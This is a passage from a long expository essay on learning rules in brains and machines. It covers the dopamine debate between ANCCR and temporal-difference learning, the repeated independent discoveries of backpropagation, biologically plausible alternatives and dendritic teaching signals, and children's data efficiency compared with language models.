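*Results from Burke and colleagues. The last column leaves out the few seconds that each trial takes.*

With gaps of up to ten minutes, mice took about the same total time to learn however many rewards they received. Mice with a ten-minute gap had a tenth as many trials as those with a one-minute gap, and learned just as soon. Their dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials, 3.6 instead of 36. The pattern did not hold for a one-hour gap, where mice should have needed only 1.3 trials.

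Temporal-difference learning with a fixed learning rate doesn't produce this result, because it predicts that an animal learns about the same amount from each trial. ANCCR does, because in that theory the animal has to estimate both parts of Bayes' rule over the same stretch of time. So if rewards come a tenth as often, each one has to count for ten times as much.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that got only six rewards a day, but a minute apart, learned as slowly as those that got fifty. Extra tones during the ten-minute gaps made no difference. In the most informative test, the tone came every minute but sugar water followed only half the time, which doubled the average gap between rewards. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of 94, so they learned after about as many tones as mice rewarded every time.

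This is strong evidence that the time between rewards sets the speed of learning, but weaker evidence against prediction errors. Burke and colleagues also tried a temporal-difference model whose learning rate grew with the time between rewards. The original model fit the mice's behavior less well than ANCCR did, and the change closed about 94% of that difference. The altered model still needed somewhat more time to learn when trials were further apart, and they object that nothing in the theory calls for the change.

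### Evidence for temporal differences

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that ANCCR can't easily explain. The researchers trained mice to expect water 75% of the time after an odor. One group then also got water at other times without warning. These mice licked less in response to the odor, and their dopamine response to it shrank. A second group got the same extra water, but after a different odor. These mice licked as much as before, and their dopamine response fell much less.

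In both groups, the original odor now preceded half of all rewards. An animal that learns only by looking back from rewards to what came before them should therefore respond to the odor the same way in both. Temporal-difference learning can account for a difference, because the response to an odor depends on how much the odor raises the expected reward. When water can arrive at any time, the mouse already expects some before it smells the odor, so the odor raises its expectation less. When a second odor announces the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing has little reason to expect any.

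This explanation depends on how the model divides up the waiting time. A version in which mice time the whole task perfectly wrongly predicts that the dopamine response to the odor will fall about as much in the second group as in the first. Namboodiri's main complaint about temporal-difference models is that researchers can choose the inputs to suit the data, which makes the theory hard to prove wrong. Qian and colleagues partly answer this complaint with artificial networks that learned their own representation of the task through training on temporal-difference errors. The learned representation was similar to the best one the researchers had designed by hand.

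Namboodiri's group replied with an experiment on forgetting. When a tone stops bringing rewards, animals stop responding to it, but they relearn quickly if the rewards return, so some memory must survive. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, trained mice on two tones that each brought sugar water half the time. They then played the first tone without rewards until the mice ignored it. Mice given only this treatment relearned the tone within a few trials once the rewards returned. But if the second tone kept bringing rewards while the first did not, mice relearned the first tone as slowly as if it were new, and 40% of them never relearned it.

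The same thing happened when the rewarded second tone came only in later sessions, more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to the first. Researchers who use prediction-error models usually explain fast relearning by supposing that the animal assigns the unrewarded trials to a new context, which protects the old memory. On that account, rewards that come days later without the first tone shouldn't affect that memory. In ANCCR they should, because the first tone did not precede them. Suppressing dopamine neurons at the moment of reward prevented the erasure. A recurrent network trained on prediction errors, similar to the approach of Qian and colleagues, also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

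So each theory has a result that the other, as it stands, can't explain. Nearly all of these experiments come from laboratories with a stake in the outcome, so it would help if others repeated them. The measure of learning is also in dispute. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, conclude that dopamine also directly affects responses such as licking, so changes in licking may not always reflect what a mouse has learned.

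### A circuit that subtracts

If neurons are wired to subtract one prediction from the next, the argument no longer rests only on behavior. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which also ran the odor experiment, looked for such wiring. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, studied dopamine neurons and a class of striatal neurons called D1 neurons. Their evidence came in two stages:

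1. They replaced the reward with a pulse of light that activated dopamine fibers after an odor. Over many days D1 neurons came to respond more to the odor, as if they were storing its value. The dopamine neurons developed a response to the odor and a dip when the pulse failed to come.
2. In untrained mice, they activated D1 neurons directly in seven different patterns. Dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the activity began and fell below their usual rate when it stopped.

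The second stage matters more because the mice had learned nothing yet. In temporal-difference learning with a discount, a constant prediction $V$ gives a slightly negative error, $\gamma V - V$, whereas a circuit that responded only to changes would stop responding if D1 activity stayed constant. The dopamine neurons settled below their usual rate, and they settled lower when the D1 activity was stronger. From this Campbell and colleagues calculated a discount of about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would be worth roughly half as much as an immediate one. Earlier studies of mice had estimated discounts of 0.56 and about 0.9.

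Campbell and colleagues found the same kind of subtraction in other parts of the striatum. They suggest that evolution may have reused a single mechanism to learn different kinds of prediction. The circuit probably includes other cells too, since D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact and would need intermediate cells to excite dopamine neurons.

The learned responses in the first stage were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa points out that the mice changed their facial movements after training, but that nobody has shown that the circuit changes their choices. In the same article, Namboodiri says the findings do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference between successive values. Uchida agrees that temporal differences don't fully explain how animals learn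 from reward.

Mammals probably compute something very close to the error signal in the engineers' algorithm, because the circuit is hard to explain otherwise. But this is probably only part of how they learn. The effect of spacing and the erased memories suggest that something else controls how much an animal learns from each reward.

### Do insects compute a prediction error?

Insects also use dopamine to learn, but it signals punishment as well as reward. In fruit flies, one cluster of dopamine neurons responds mainly to sugar and another to electric shock. The two clusters signal to different parts of the mushroom bodies, where dopamine weakens the connections that are carrying a smell at that moment. Whether the fly then approaches or avoids the smell depends on which connections have weakened.

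In honeybees, a related chemical, octopamine, can signal reward. In 1993 Martin Hammer activated a single octopamine neuron just after a bee had smelled an odor, and the bee learned the odor as if it had received sugar. The neuron also came to respond to a learned odor, and it responded less to sugar when the learned odor came first. Dopamine neurons in monkeys change in the same way. Crickets show blocking, which we would also expect if they learn from prediction errors.

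The case is weaker for fruit flies, because researchers have looked for blocking in them without clearly finding it. Burke and colleagues mention work in flies that interprets dopamine as controlling how fast they learn instead of signaling an error. So bees and crickets probably compute some kind of prediction error, but flies may not. The simpler error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule would explain most of the insect evidence, and there is much less reason to think insects compare predictions from moment to moment.

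Bennett's history of the brain places reinforcement learning in early vertebrates. If bees compute prediction errors, either the ability is older than vertebrates or it evolved more than once. Neither possibility fits well with the idea that it arose by a lucky accident in the vertebrate line. Among vertebrates, at least, the temporal-difference version doesn't seem confined to mammals, since *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning* reports similar signals in domestic chicks.

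### What if the brain's rule is different?

If Namboodiri is right that mice learn backward from rewards, engineers have missed the brain's rule but still have one that works. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Uchida points out that temporal-difference learning reached human level at backgammon in the 1990s, on computers far weaker than today's, and that its descendants have beaten people at much harder tasks. These results show that learning from delayed rewards doesn't require the mouse's rule, though they don't show that mice use temporal-difference learning. Engineers could therefore do without the mouse's rule even if evolution had been extremely lucky to find it.

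The brain's rule might still have better sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Some mice learned in nine trials while others needed 94, but both groups took equally long, so most of the second group's extra rewards did not speed up learning. Such a rule would be of little use to a program that can easily play millions of simulated games. It might suit a robot that succeeds only a few times a day.

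An engineer can add this feature without understanding dopamine by making the learning rate proportional to the time since the last reward. Suppose a program rewarded every minute has a rate of 0.01, and one rewarded every ten minutes has a rate of 0.1. After 100 minutes, the first has received 100 rewards and predicts 0.63, while the second has received ten and predicts 0.65.

If the brain does use temporal differences, engineers already have that part of its method. They would still need a way to decide what the predictions should be about, which was the weak point of the models of waiting mice. They would also need a way to use the error to correct the right connections, because a burst of dopamine reaches a great many connections at once and carries no information about which ones were responsible for the error.

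## How often have engineers found the same learning rules independently?

Engineers use backpropagation to work out which connections caused an error. People in several fields discovered this method, often independently, so it is probably not hard for people to find, unless they all started from the same earlier idea.

### The discoveries of backpropagation

| Who and when | What they had | What they lacked |
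|---|---|---|
| Henry Kelley, 1960; Arthur Bryson, 1961–62 | A backward calculation of how each control setting affects a final result | An application to learning |
| Shun'ichi Amari, 1967 | Error-reducing training for networks with several layers, and a working simulation | A following outside Japan |
| Seppo Linnainmaa, 1970 | An efficient method for any chain of calculations, with code | Any mention of neural networks |
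| Paul Werbos, 1971–74 | The method, and a plan to use it on neural networks | Support for the plan |
| David Parker, 1982–85; Yann LeCun, 1985 | The method or a close relative, for neural networks | A wide audience |
| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, 1982–86 | The method, and experiments showing what networks could learn with it | Knowledge of the earlier work |

Kelley and Bryson worked on control theory, the mathematics of steering things such as aircraft. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that training a neural network is a standard control theory problem, and that neural network researchers had rediscovered Kelley's and Bryson's formulas. Dreyfus had derived the formulas in 1962 from the chain rule, the calculus rule for following a change through several steps.

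Most artificial neurons of the 1960s had an output of either 0 or 1. Slightly adjusting a connection usually leaves such an output unchanged, so there is no way to tell whether the adjustment helped. Amari used units with graded outputs instead. In HORIBA's *AIの歴史と発展 これからの社会と文明* (2025), he recalls that his simulated network learned to separate two groups of patterns that a single layer could not. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists this among early work on reducing errors step by step, but credits Linnainmaa with the first explicit, efficient method for networks of any shape.

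People in several fields independently discovered that they could work backwards through a calculation to find how each input affects the result. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) reports that Linnainmaa found the method while studying how rounding errors build up in long computer calculations. Others arrived at it while modeling chemical processes, designing electronic circuits and writing compilers (programs that translate code for a computer). Griewank rediscovered it himself in 1987, when a colleague challenged him with a problem. In a network with a million connections, testing each connection separately takes about a million runs, but working backwards gives the effect of every connection in the time of a few runs.

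Werbos reached backpropagation by trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. According to *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on interviews with the inventors, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told him that everybody knew neurons produce only 0s and 1s. Werbos's examiners at Harvard first doubted that the method would work, then decided it was too simple for a doctorate. He finally used it in his 1974 thesis to forecast political change.

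Rumelhart arrived at backpropagation by extending a single-layer training rule to several layers. Hinton at first argued that it would fail, partly because training might get stuck at a mediocre solution that no small change could improve. He spent the next few years on another method and returned to backpropagation only when that method proved even slower. None of his ten students would help, because they thought real neurons could not send graded signals. He wrote the program himself over a weekend and nearly gave up again because the connection strengths it learned looked wrong, but then he noticed that the network was making no errors.

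Researchers still argue about who deserves credit for backpropagation. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that many histories are misleading and pointed to work from the 1960s and 1970s. In a reply reported by Synced (2020), Hinton said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that the 1986 paper failed to cite earlier inventors because he and his coauthors didn't know about them. He claimed credit for showing clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations. The two positions are compatible, since Schmidhuber's concerns who found the method first and Hinton's concerns who made it popular.

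Werbos's complaint matters more here because it concerns independence. He believed his idea had spread by word of mouth to Rumelhart's group, though he accused nobody of plagiarism. Rumelhart said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the group also learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery. There is no good evidence against Rumelhart's account, but nobody can rule out that his group heard of the idea indirectly.

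### One rule from electronics and from rats

The single-layer rule that Rumelhart extended came from Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who published it in 1960. Their first machine had 16 switches for entering a pattern, a voltmeter that showed the error and knobs for correcting the connection strengths by hand. If the desired output is $d$, the rule reduces the squared error $E$ by changing each strength in proportion to

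$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i} = \Big(d - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)\,x_i, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2.$$

Let $x_i$ be 1 if an animal perceives cue $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $d$ be the reward. The result is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, published 12 years later. Sutton and Barto pointed out the match in 1981.

This is an especially good case of independent discovery because the two pairs of researchers began in different places. Widrow and Hoff started from squared error, which mathematicians had used since the early nineteenth century, while Rescorla and Wagner started from the behavior of animals. Widrow later said that he had been trying to "do some engineering," not to model nature. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) describes uses of Widrow and Hoff's rule, such as removing echoes from long-distance telephone calls.

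### Memories that complete themselves

An associative memory retrieves a whole pattern from part of it, as when a few notes bring back a song. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that does this. In a common version, each unit is either +1 or −1. To store a pattern, we set the connection between two units to the product of their values in the pattern, $w_{ij} = x_i x_j$, which is a form of Hebb's rule. To store several patterns, we add the products.

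Suppose we store (+1, +1, −1, −1) and then start the network at (+1, −1, −1, −1), with the second unit wrong. That unit is connected to the other three with strengths +1, −1 and −1, so its total input is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Because the total is positive, the unit switches to +1 and the network has recovered the pattern. The other three units already have the right signs and stay as they are. Hopfield showed that no such update can increase a quantity he called energy,

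$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is the current value of unit $i$. If the units update one at a time, the network must therefore settle down. It can reliably store only about 15 patterns for every 100 units.

Amari had published a similar memory model in 1972, and the physicist William Little described persistent states in such networks in 1974. Sompolinsky also mentions the groups of Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen. Hopfield's main addition was the energy argument, which connected these networks to the physics of disordered magnets called spin glasses. After Hopfield and Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Grossberg objected in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* that the model in Hopfield's 1984 follow-up was one Grossberg had published more than a decade earlier.

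Associative memory is weaker evidence than backpropagation that people can easily find a learning rule from scratch, because the researchers who developed it were building on similar ideas. Hebb's 1949 book and simplified all-or-none neurons were already widely known.

### What repeated discovery can show

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that repeated discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 repeated discoveries, of which 179 were each made by two people or groups, 51 by three, and 17 by five or more.

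The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later argued that chance could produce such a pattern. His counts roughly fit a Poisson distribution with an average of about one discovery per idea. An idea then has an 18% chance of exactly two discoveries and a 6% chance of exactly three, a ratio of 3 to 1, compared with Merton's 3.5 to 1. But under the same distribution, each idea also has a 37% chance that nobody finds it, so two discoveries of the same rule don't show that somebody was bound to find it.

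Five discoveries are much better evidence. If an idea is discovered five times on average, the chance that nobody discovers it is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. Among ideas that somebody discovers, five or more discoveries are nearly 100 times as likely when the average is five as when it is one. Backpropagation was discovered at least five times, by control theorists (counted together as one), Linnainmaa, Werbos, Parker and Rumelhart's group, even leaving out Amari and LeCun.

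If ideas averaged one discoverer each, a list like Merton's would also have only about four ideas with five or more discoverers, but his had 17. Some ideas are probably much easier to find than others. But historians also search harder for forerunners of famous ideas, which inflates the count for backpropagation. For example, hardly anyone cited Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s.

Once everyone knows a learning rule, nobody can discover it independently, much as the first lineage to fill a niche can keep others from evolving the same trait. Backpropagation remained obscure long enough for people to keep discovering it independently.

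### Were the discoveries really independent?

Everyone who independently discovered backpropagation had calculus, so their discoveries show that it is easy to find for people with calculus. Similarly, the many origins of eyes show that eyes evolve easily in animals with opsins. The background matters because a rule is unlikely to be found without it. Suppose a rule depends on one piece of background that has a 50% chance of existing. Even if we would expect five discoveries wherever the background exists, the chance of no discoveries is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.007, or about 50%. Engineers have calculus, so backpropagation should be easy for them to find, but its repeated discovery doesn't show how easy it is to find rules that depend on mathematics nobody has developed.

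Some of the discoverers also had professional ties. Werbos had studied control theory, and one of his examiners, Larry Ho, had written a textbook on it with Bryson. Werbos later acknowledged that he could have derived his method from control theory, though he found a direct proof easier. Yet Ho doubted that the method would work. So the connection to neural networks was not obvious even to an expert who knew the formulas.

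Ideas about the brain both helped and hindered this research. They gave Werbos, Amari and Rumelhart a reason to train networks at all. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* describes how the group behind the 1986 paper had earlier modeled letters and words as connected units. But the belief that real neurons are all-or-none held researchers back. It gave Minsky a reason to dismiss Werbos, and it gave Hinton's students a reason to refuse to help. Widrow's group tried for years to train two layers of units with sharp thresholds at once. He later said they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

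Control theorists and numerical analysts found the same mathematics without trying to imitate brains. Engineers therefore didn't need the brain to discover it, though the brain did suggest a use for it. The same is true of the Widrow-Hoff rule. Associative memory drew more on ideas about the brain, since its learning rule came from Hebb's proposal about synapses. Temporal-difference learning is in between, because Sutton and Barto drew on animal behavior but Samuel apparently didn't.

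The biggest weakness of this evidence is that it includes only rules that people found and that worked. If AI also needs a rule so obscure that nobody has thought of it, that rule can't appear in a list of repeated discoveries. But a rule can also seem harder to find than it is. Someone surveying neural network research in 1965 would have found able people, including Widrow's group, stuck on how to train several layers, even though control theorists had already published most of the solution.

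### Decades against millions of years

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of the all-or-none neuron in 1943. Amari published his method 24 years later, in 1967, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their paper in 1986, 43 years after the neuron model. Evolution took between 70 million and 200 million years to get from the common ancestor of jellyfish and arthropods to the brain of *Jianfengia*, so on these figures engineers were millions of times faster.

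This ratio depends mostly on when we start counting. If we start in 1676, when Leibniz wrote down the chain rule, backpropagation took almost 300 years. We could also include the hundreds of millions of years it took for brains capable of calculus to evolve. Evolution's time is just as hard to measure, because nobody knows when animals acquired their best learning rules, or whether any of those rules resembles backpropagation. Animals may have had a good rule for most of the time before *Jianfengia*.

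Observation selection makes the comparison even less useful, because observers who could not exist without a learning rule will always find that evolution produced it in time. We would still be here if engineers had never found backpropagation, so their success is evidence about how hard it is for people to find, and that evidence is equally strong however long evolution took.

### Why success took another quarter century

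Backpropagation did not transform AI in 1986. Minsky thought it converged too slowly to be practical, and said that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. His colleague Seymour Papert pointed out that researchers could easily have run the new demonstrations on the computers of 1970. Papert was right about the early experiments, but Minsky was also partly right, because the later successes needed far more computing power.

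The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski used backpropagation to train a speaking network called NETtalk, which had 18,629 connection strengths. It coped well with new words, though critics had warned that so many connection strengths would let it memorize its examples without learning anything general. Machine learning researchers later largely lost interest in backpropagation, though psychologists kept using it. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an interview in which Hinton recalled that this happened after a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at recognizing handwritten digits.

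The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Their network had about 60 million connection strengths, more than 3,000 times as many as NETtalk. They used two graphics chips built for video games to train it on 1.2 million labeled pictures, a collection that did not exist in the 1980s. Allowed five guesses per picture, the network was wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next best entry.

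Researchers had also learned how to train networks with many layers. The smooth units of the 1980s had a slope of at most 1/4, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by that slope at every layer. Unless large connection strengths make up for it, the signal shrinks to less than a millionth after ten layers, and the earliest layers hardly learn. The 2012 network used units with a slope of 1 when active. Better starting values for the connections also helped deep networks learn, and randomly switching off units during training kept the network from merely memorizing its examples. The network still used backpropagation, the method from 1986, to find each connection's share of the error.

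## Does the brain have a better learning algorithm than backpropagation?

Backpropagation solves the problem of credit assignment, or working out which connections caused a result. Brains must solve it too, probably in some other way. If the brain's way is much better, it could be the indispensable algorithm that AI lacks.

### Credit in a chain of three units

Suppose unit A sends its signal to unit B, and B sends its signal to unit C. Each unit multiplies what it receives by the strength of the connection. The input to A is 1, and the connections into A, B and C have strengths of 2, 0.5 and 3, so A's activity is 2, B's is 1 and C's is 3. The right answer is 4, so C's error is 1.

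Backpropagation works backwards from there. Increasing B raises C by three times as much, so B's error is 1 × 3 = 3. Increasing A raises B by half as much, so A's error is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Each connection then changes by the product of the signal it carried, the error of the unit it feeds, and a learning rate, here 0.01.

| Connection | Old strength | Signal it carried | Error of the unit it feeds | New strength |
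|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.015 |
| A to B | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.56 |
| B to C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.01 |

With the new strengths the output is 3.40, which is closer to 4. The middle connection changed most because it carried the strongest signal to the unit with the largest error. In a bigger network each unit feeds many others, and its error adds up what comes back from all of them:

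$$\delta_j = f'_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the error of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $k$, and $f'_j$ is the slope of the unit's function (always 1 in the chain above).

### Why neurons can't do this literally

To calculate B's error, we needed the strength of the connection from B to C, which was 3. A chemical synapse mostly sends signals one way, so a brain would need a second connection from C back to B, and the two strengths would have to keep matching as the brain learned. In Universities Canada's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton makes the broader point that backpropagation works only if the network has a perfect model of itself, and he doubts that the brain has one.

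Timing is another difficulty. The program has to remember every unit's activity while the errors travel back, and it stops processing new input in the meantime, but someone listening to a conversation can't pause like that. In 2022, Hinton wrote that there was "no convincing evidence that cortex explicitly propagates error derivatives" or stores activity for a backward pass, according to TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022). He also noted that connections between visual areas of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, run in loops and do not mirror each other.

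Errors can also be negative, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times. Dopamine neurons can signal negative errors only crudely, by firing below their resting rate.

Not everyone thinks these obstacles are serious. According to the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, a "widespread and persistent belief" that backpropagation is incompatible with biology has lasted since Francis Crick published a skeptical article in 1989, even though researchers have long had proposals for how neurons could do something equivalent. Most of these proposals drop one of the requirements and show that learning still works.

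### What neurons might do instead

Feedback alignment, one of three alternatives that Quanta Magazine (2021) describes, doesn't need backward connections that match the forward ones. It sends errors back through connections with fixed, random strengths. The forward connections adapt to the backward ones. Otherwise, a backward connection with the wrong sign would make the network correct its mistakes in the wrong direction.

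In the same chain, suppose A's activity is fixed at 2, both later connections start at 0, the backward connection from C to B is −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. C's error is 4, so B receives an error of −4, and the connection from A to B becomes negative. This makes B's activity negative, so at the next step the connection from B to C also becomes negative, matching the sign of the backward connection. After two steps the strengths are −1.6 and −0.64, and the output is 2 × −1.6 × −0.64, or about 2, which is halfway to the target of 4. The theory therefore predicts that forward connections will come to agree with backward ones that began at random. In practice the method has performed much worse than backpropagation in deep networks that learn to recognize difficult images.

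In predictive coding, each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the layer below, and some neurons signal only the difference between the predicted and actual activity. Each connection can then learn from the activity at its own two ends. If brains work this way, they should contain neurons that fall silent when the input matches the prediction. They may well need separate neurons for "more than predicted" and "less than predicted", since firing rates can't be negative. In equilibrium propagation, the article's third alternative, the network settles once by itself and once with its output nudged toward the right answer, and each connection changes according to the difference between the two settled states. Brains that learn this way should show two distinguishable phases of activity, so the difficulty with timing remains.

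In another group of theories, error signals are carried by dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. Pyramidal neurons, the main neurons of the cortex, receive most of their sensory information near the cell body and most feedback from other areas on distant branches. A neuron could therefore receive corrections on its distant branches without interrupting its ordinary work. If so, those branches should carry information that the cell body lacks, and neurons that need opposite corrections should receive opposite signals.

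In 2024, Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed a more radical change called prospective configuration. Neurons first settle into the activity they ought to have, and the connections then change to make that activity permanent. Backpropagation changes the connections first, and the activity changes as a result.

Suppose the sight of a café makes you expect both music and the smell of coffee through one shared unit, and every connection strength and activity equals 1. One day you smell coffee but hear no music. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the shared unit to "music", but it also weakens the connection into the shared unit, which lowers the expectation of coffee. By the time the expectation of music has dropped to 0.85, the expectation of coffee has dropped to 0.92, although the original expectation of coffee was correct.

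In a simple version of prospective configuration, the sight of the café and the coffee each pull the shared unit toward 1 and the silence pulls it toward 0, so it first settles at the average, 2/3. That is too low to predict the coffee, so the connection to "coffee" grows while the others shrink. With a learning rate of 0.2, one round lowers the prediction for music to 0.85 but leaves the one for coffee at 0.97, so learning one thing disrupts the rest less than it does with backpropagation.

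University of Oxford's *New research shows that the way the brain learns is different* (2024) describes this principle as better than the one AI systems use. The evidence for it comes from simulations and from how well they fit earlier experiments on learning. The decisive evidence would be observing neurons shift to their new activity before their synapses change.

### Teaching signals in mouse dendrites

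A neuron's own error signal is hard to find in a living brain because nobody knows what the neuron should have done. Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT solved this by inventing a task in which the experimenters decided what counted as an error. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) picked eight or ten neurons in one area of a mouse's cortex and randomly split them into a "plus" group and a "minus" group. The mouse watched a striped pattern that rotated toward a target angle when the plus group was more active and away from it when the minus group was. If the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water.

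The team set the target so that a mouse would reach it about half the time with its ordinary brain activity. Six mice trained for two weeks, and from the ninth day their average success rate stayed above 75%. They improved mostly by reducing the activity of the minus neurons.

Meanwhile the researchers used a microscope to measure calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, both near the cell body and far out along the dendrite. The two signals usually rise together, so they checked whether each dendritic signal was larger or smaller than usual for a cell-body signal of that size. In all six mice, the dendritic signals were relatively large in plus neurons and relatively small in minus neurons when the mouse's error was shrinking, and the pattern reversed when the error was growing. A signal broadcast equally to every neuron, as dopamine roughly is, should have affected both groups in the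 same way.

In other mice, the team used light to switch on inhibitory neurons that quiet the distant dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice no longer learned normally. The McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* reports that the study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026 and that Harnett considers it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

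The signals were faint. Using the dendrites alone, a program was right 57% of the time about whether a trial was about to succeed and 63% of the time about whether one had just succeeded, compared with 50% for guessing. Quieting the dendrites may also have disrupted other things the mice needed for the task, so their failure to learn doesn't prove that the missing signals teach the neurons. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals change synapses or only contribute to the neurons' moment-to-moment activity.

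The experiment also doesn't show that the cortex uses backpropagation. The dendrites tracked whether the error was rising or falling, but not its size, which backpropagation would need. Francioni and colleagues say the results may also fit target propagation, in which each neuron receives a desired level of activity instead of an error. They don't know whether one layer of neurons passes errors to the next. Still, if other laboratories replicate the result, the old objection that brains can't deliver corrections to individual neurons is wrong, at least for this area of the mouse cortex.

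Dendrites may not always need feedback about right and wrong to learn. The Transmitter's *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* describes recordings in which dendrites changed before cell bodies did when an animal entered a new environment. Muller, whose laboratory simulates such neurons, takes this as evidence that learning in dendrites begins unsupervised, picking up patterns in the input without that feedback.

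If simple rules can grow a working error pathway, evolution didn't have to specify the brain's backward wiring connection by connection. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes a simulation by Qianli Liao, Liu Ziyin, Yulu Gan, Harnett and others that started with randomly connected units and simple rules for when a connection should change. The units organized themselves into a network that could learn from data, including the machinery that adjusted its connections. Liao argues that a model of the brain should have to organize itself this way, because the brain has no outside designer.

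### Learning from fewer examples

Whatever rule the brain uses, people seem to learn far more from each example than AI does. Language is the easiest case to measure. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that large language models typically train on trillions. Even one trillion words is 10,000 times what the child hears. The usual account of AI progress is that performance comes from more data and computing power. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern counts this gap among the anomalies that account does not explain.

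The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, limited to 100 million and 10 million words, and a new one that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. Models may train on the text up to ten times, with no limit on computing power, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). In the 10-million-word track, the 2025 winner on language tasks learned by guessing hidden words, and its training method adjusted which words to hide as training went on.

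The organizers of the first challenge reported that its winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests focus heavily on grammar, such as preferring "the cats sleep" to "the cats sleeps", and doing well on them requires far less than talking like a twelve-year-old. But these models used backpropagation, so a child's ability to learn grammar from so few words is poor evidence that the child has a better learning rule. Children's knowledge and reasoning are better evidence, because small models trained on little text remain far behind in both.

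The learning rule is only one possible explanation for how quickly children learn. Children don't start from scratch, since evolution has already selected for brains that learn the right things. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution built many specialized cost functions into the brain. A cost function is the measure of failure that training reduces. A baby with a built-in interest in faces and voices will learn about people sooner than one who finds everything equally interesting, even if both use the same rule to change their synapses.

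Children also take in more than words. If the eyes send the brain about a megabyte a second, a four-year-old awake for twelve hours a day has received some 60 trillion bytes, about as much as ten trillion words of text. Most of this is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so vision can't account for the whole gap in language. Adding images hasn't yet helped language models much. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, no entry in the track that combined images and text beat the organizers' baseline models.

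Finally, children choose much of their experience. A toddler who wonders whether a whale is a fish can ask, while a language model in its main phase of training learns the answer only if it appears in the text. BabyLM has added a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, which is one way to test how much this ability to choose matters.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. It would help to give a network a child's senses, built-in interests and freedom to explore, train it with backpropagation, and see how much of the gap remained.

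### Learning without forgetting

The psychologist Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the average 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words and learns another 6,000 by age 60, or about one every two days, without losing the old ones. In standard use, a language model's connection strengths stop changing when training ends, so it permanently learns no new words until the developer trains it again. It can use new words that appear in its context window, the text available to it while answering, but this doesn't change its connection strengths.

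Training could continue, but backpropagation tends to overwrite what a network has already learned. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a connection strength of 1, and has learned to output 2 when both are on. We then train it on a new case, in which only the first input is on and the right output is 0. Only the first connection carried a signal, so only its strength changes, falling to 0. The unit now gets the new case right but outputs 1 instead of 2 on the old one. Strengths of 0 and 2 would have suited both cases, and training would have found them if we had mixed old examples in with the new.

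Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

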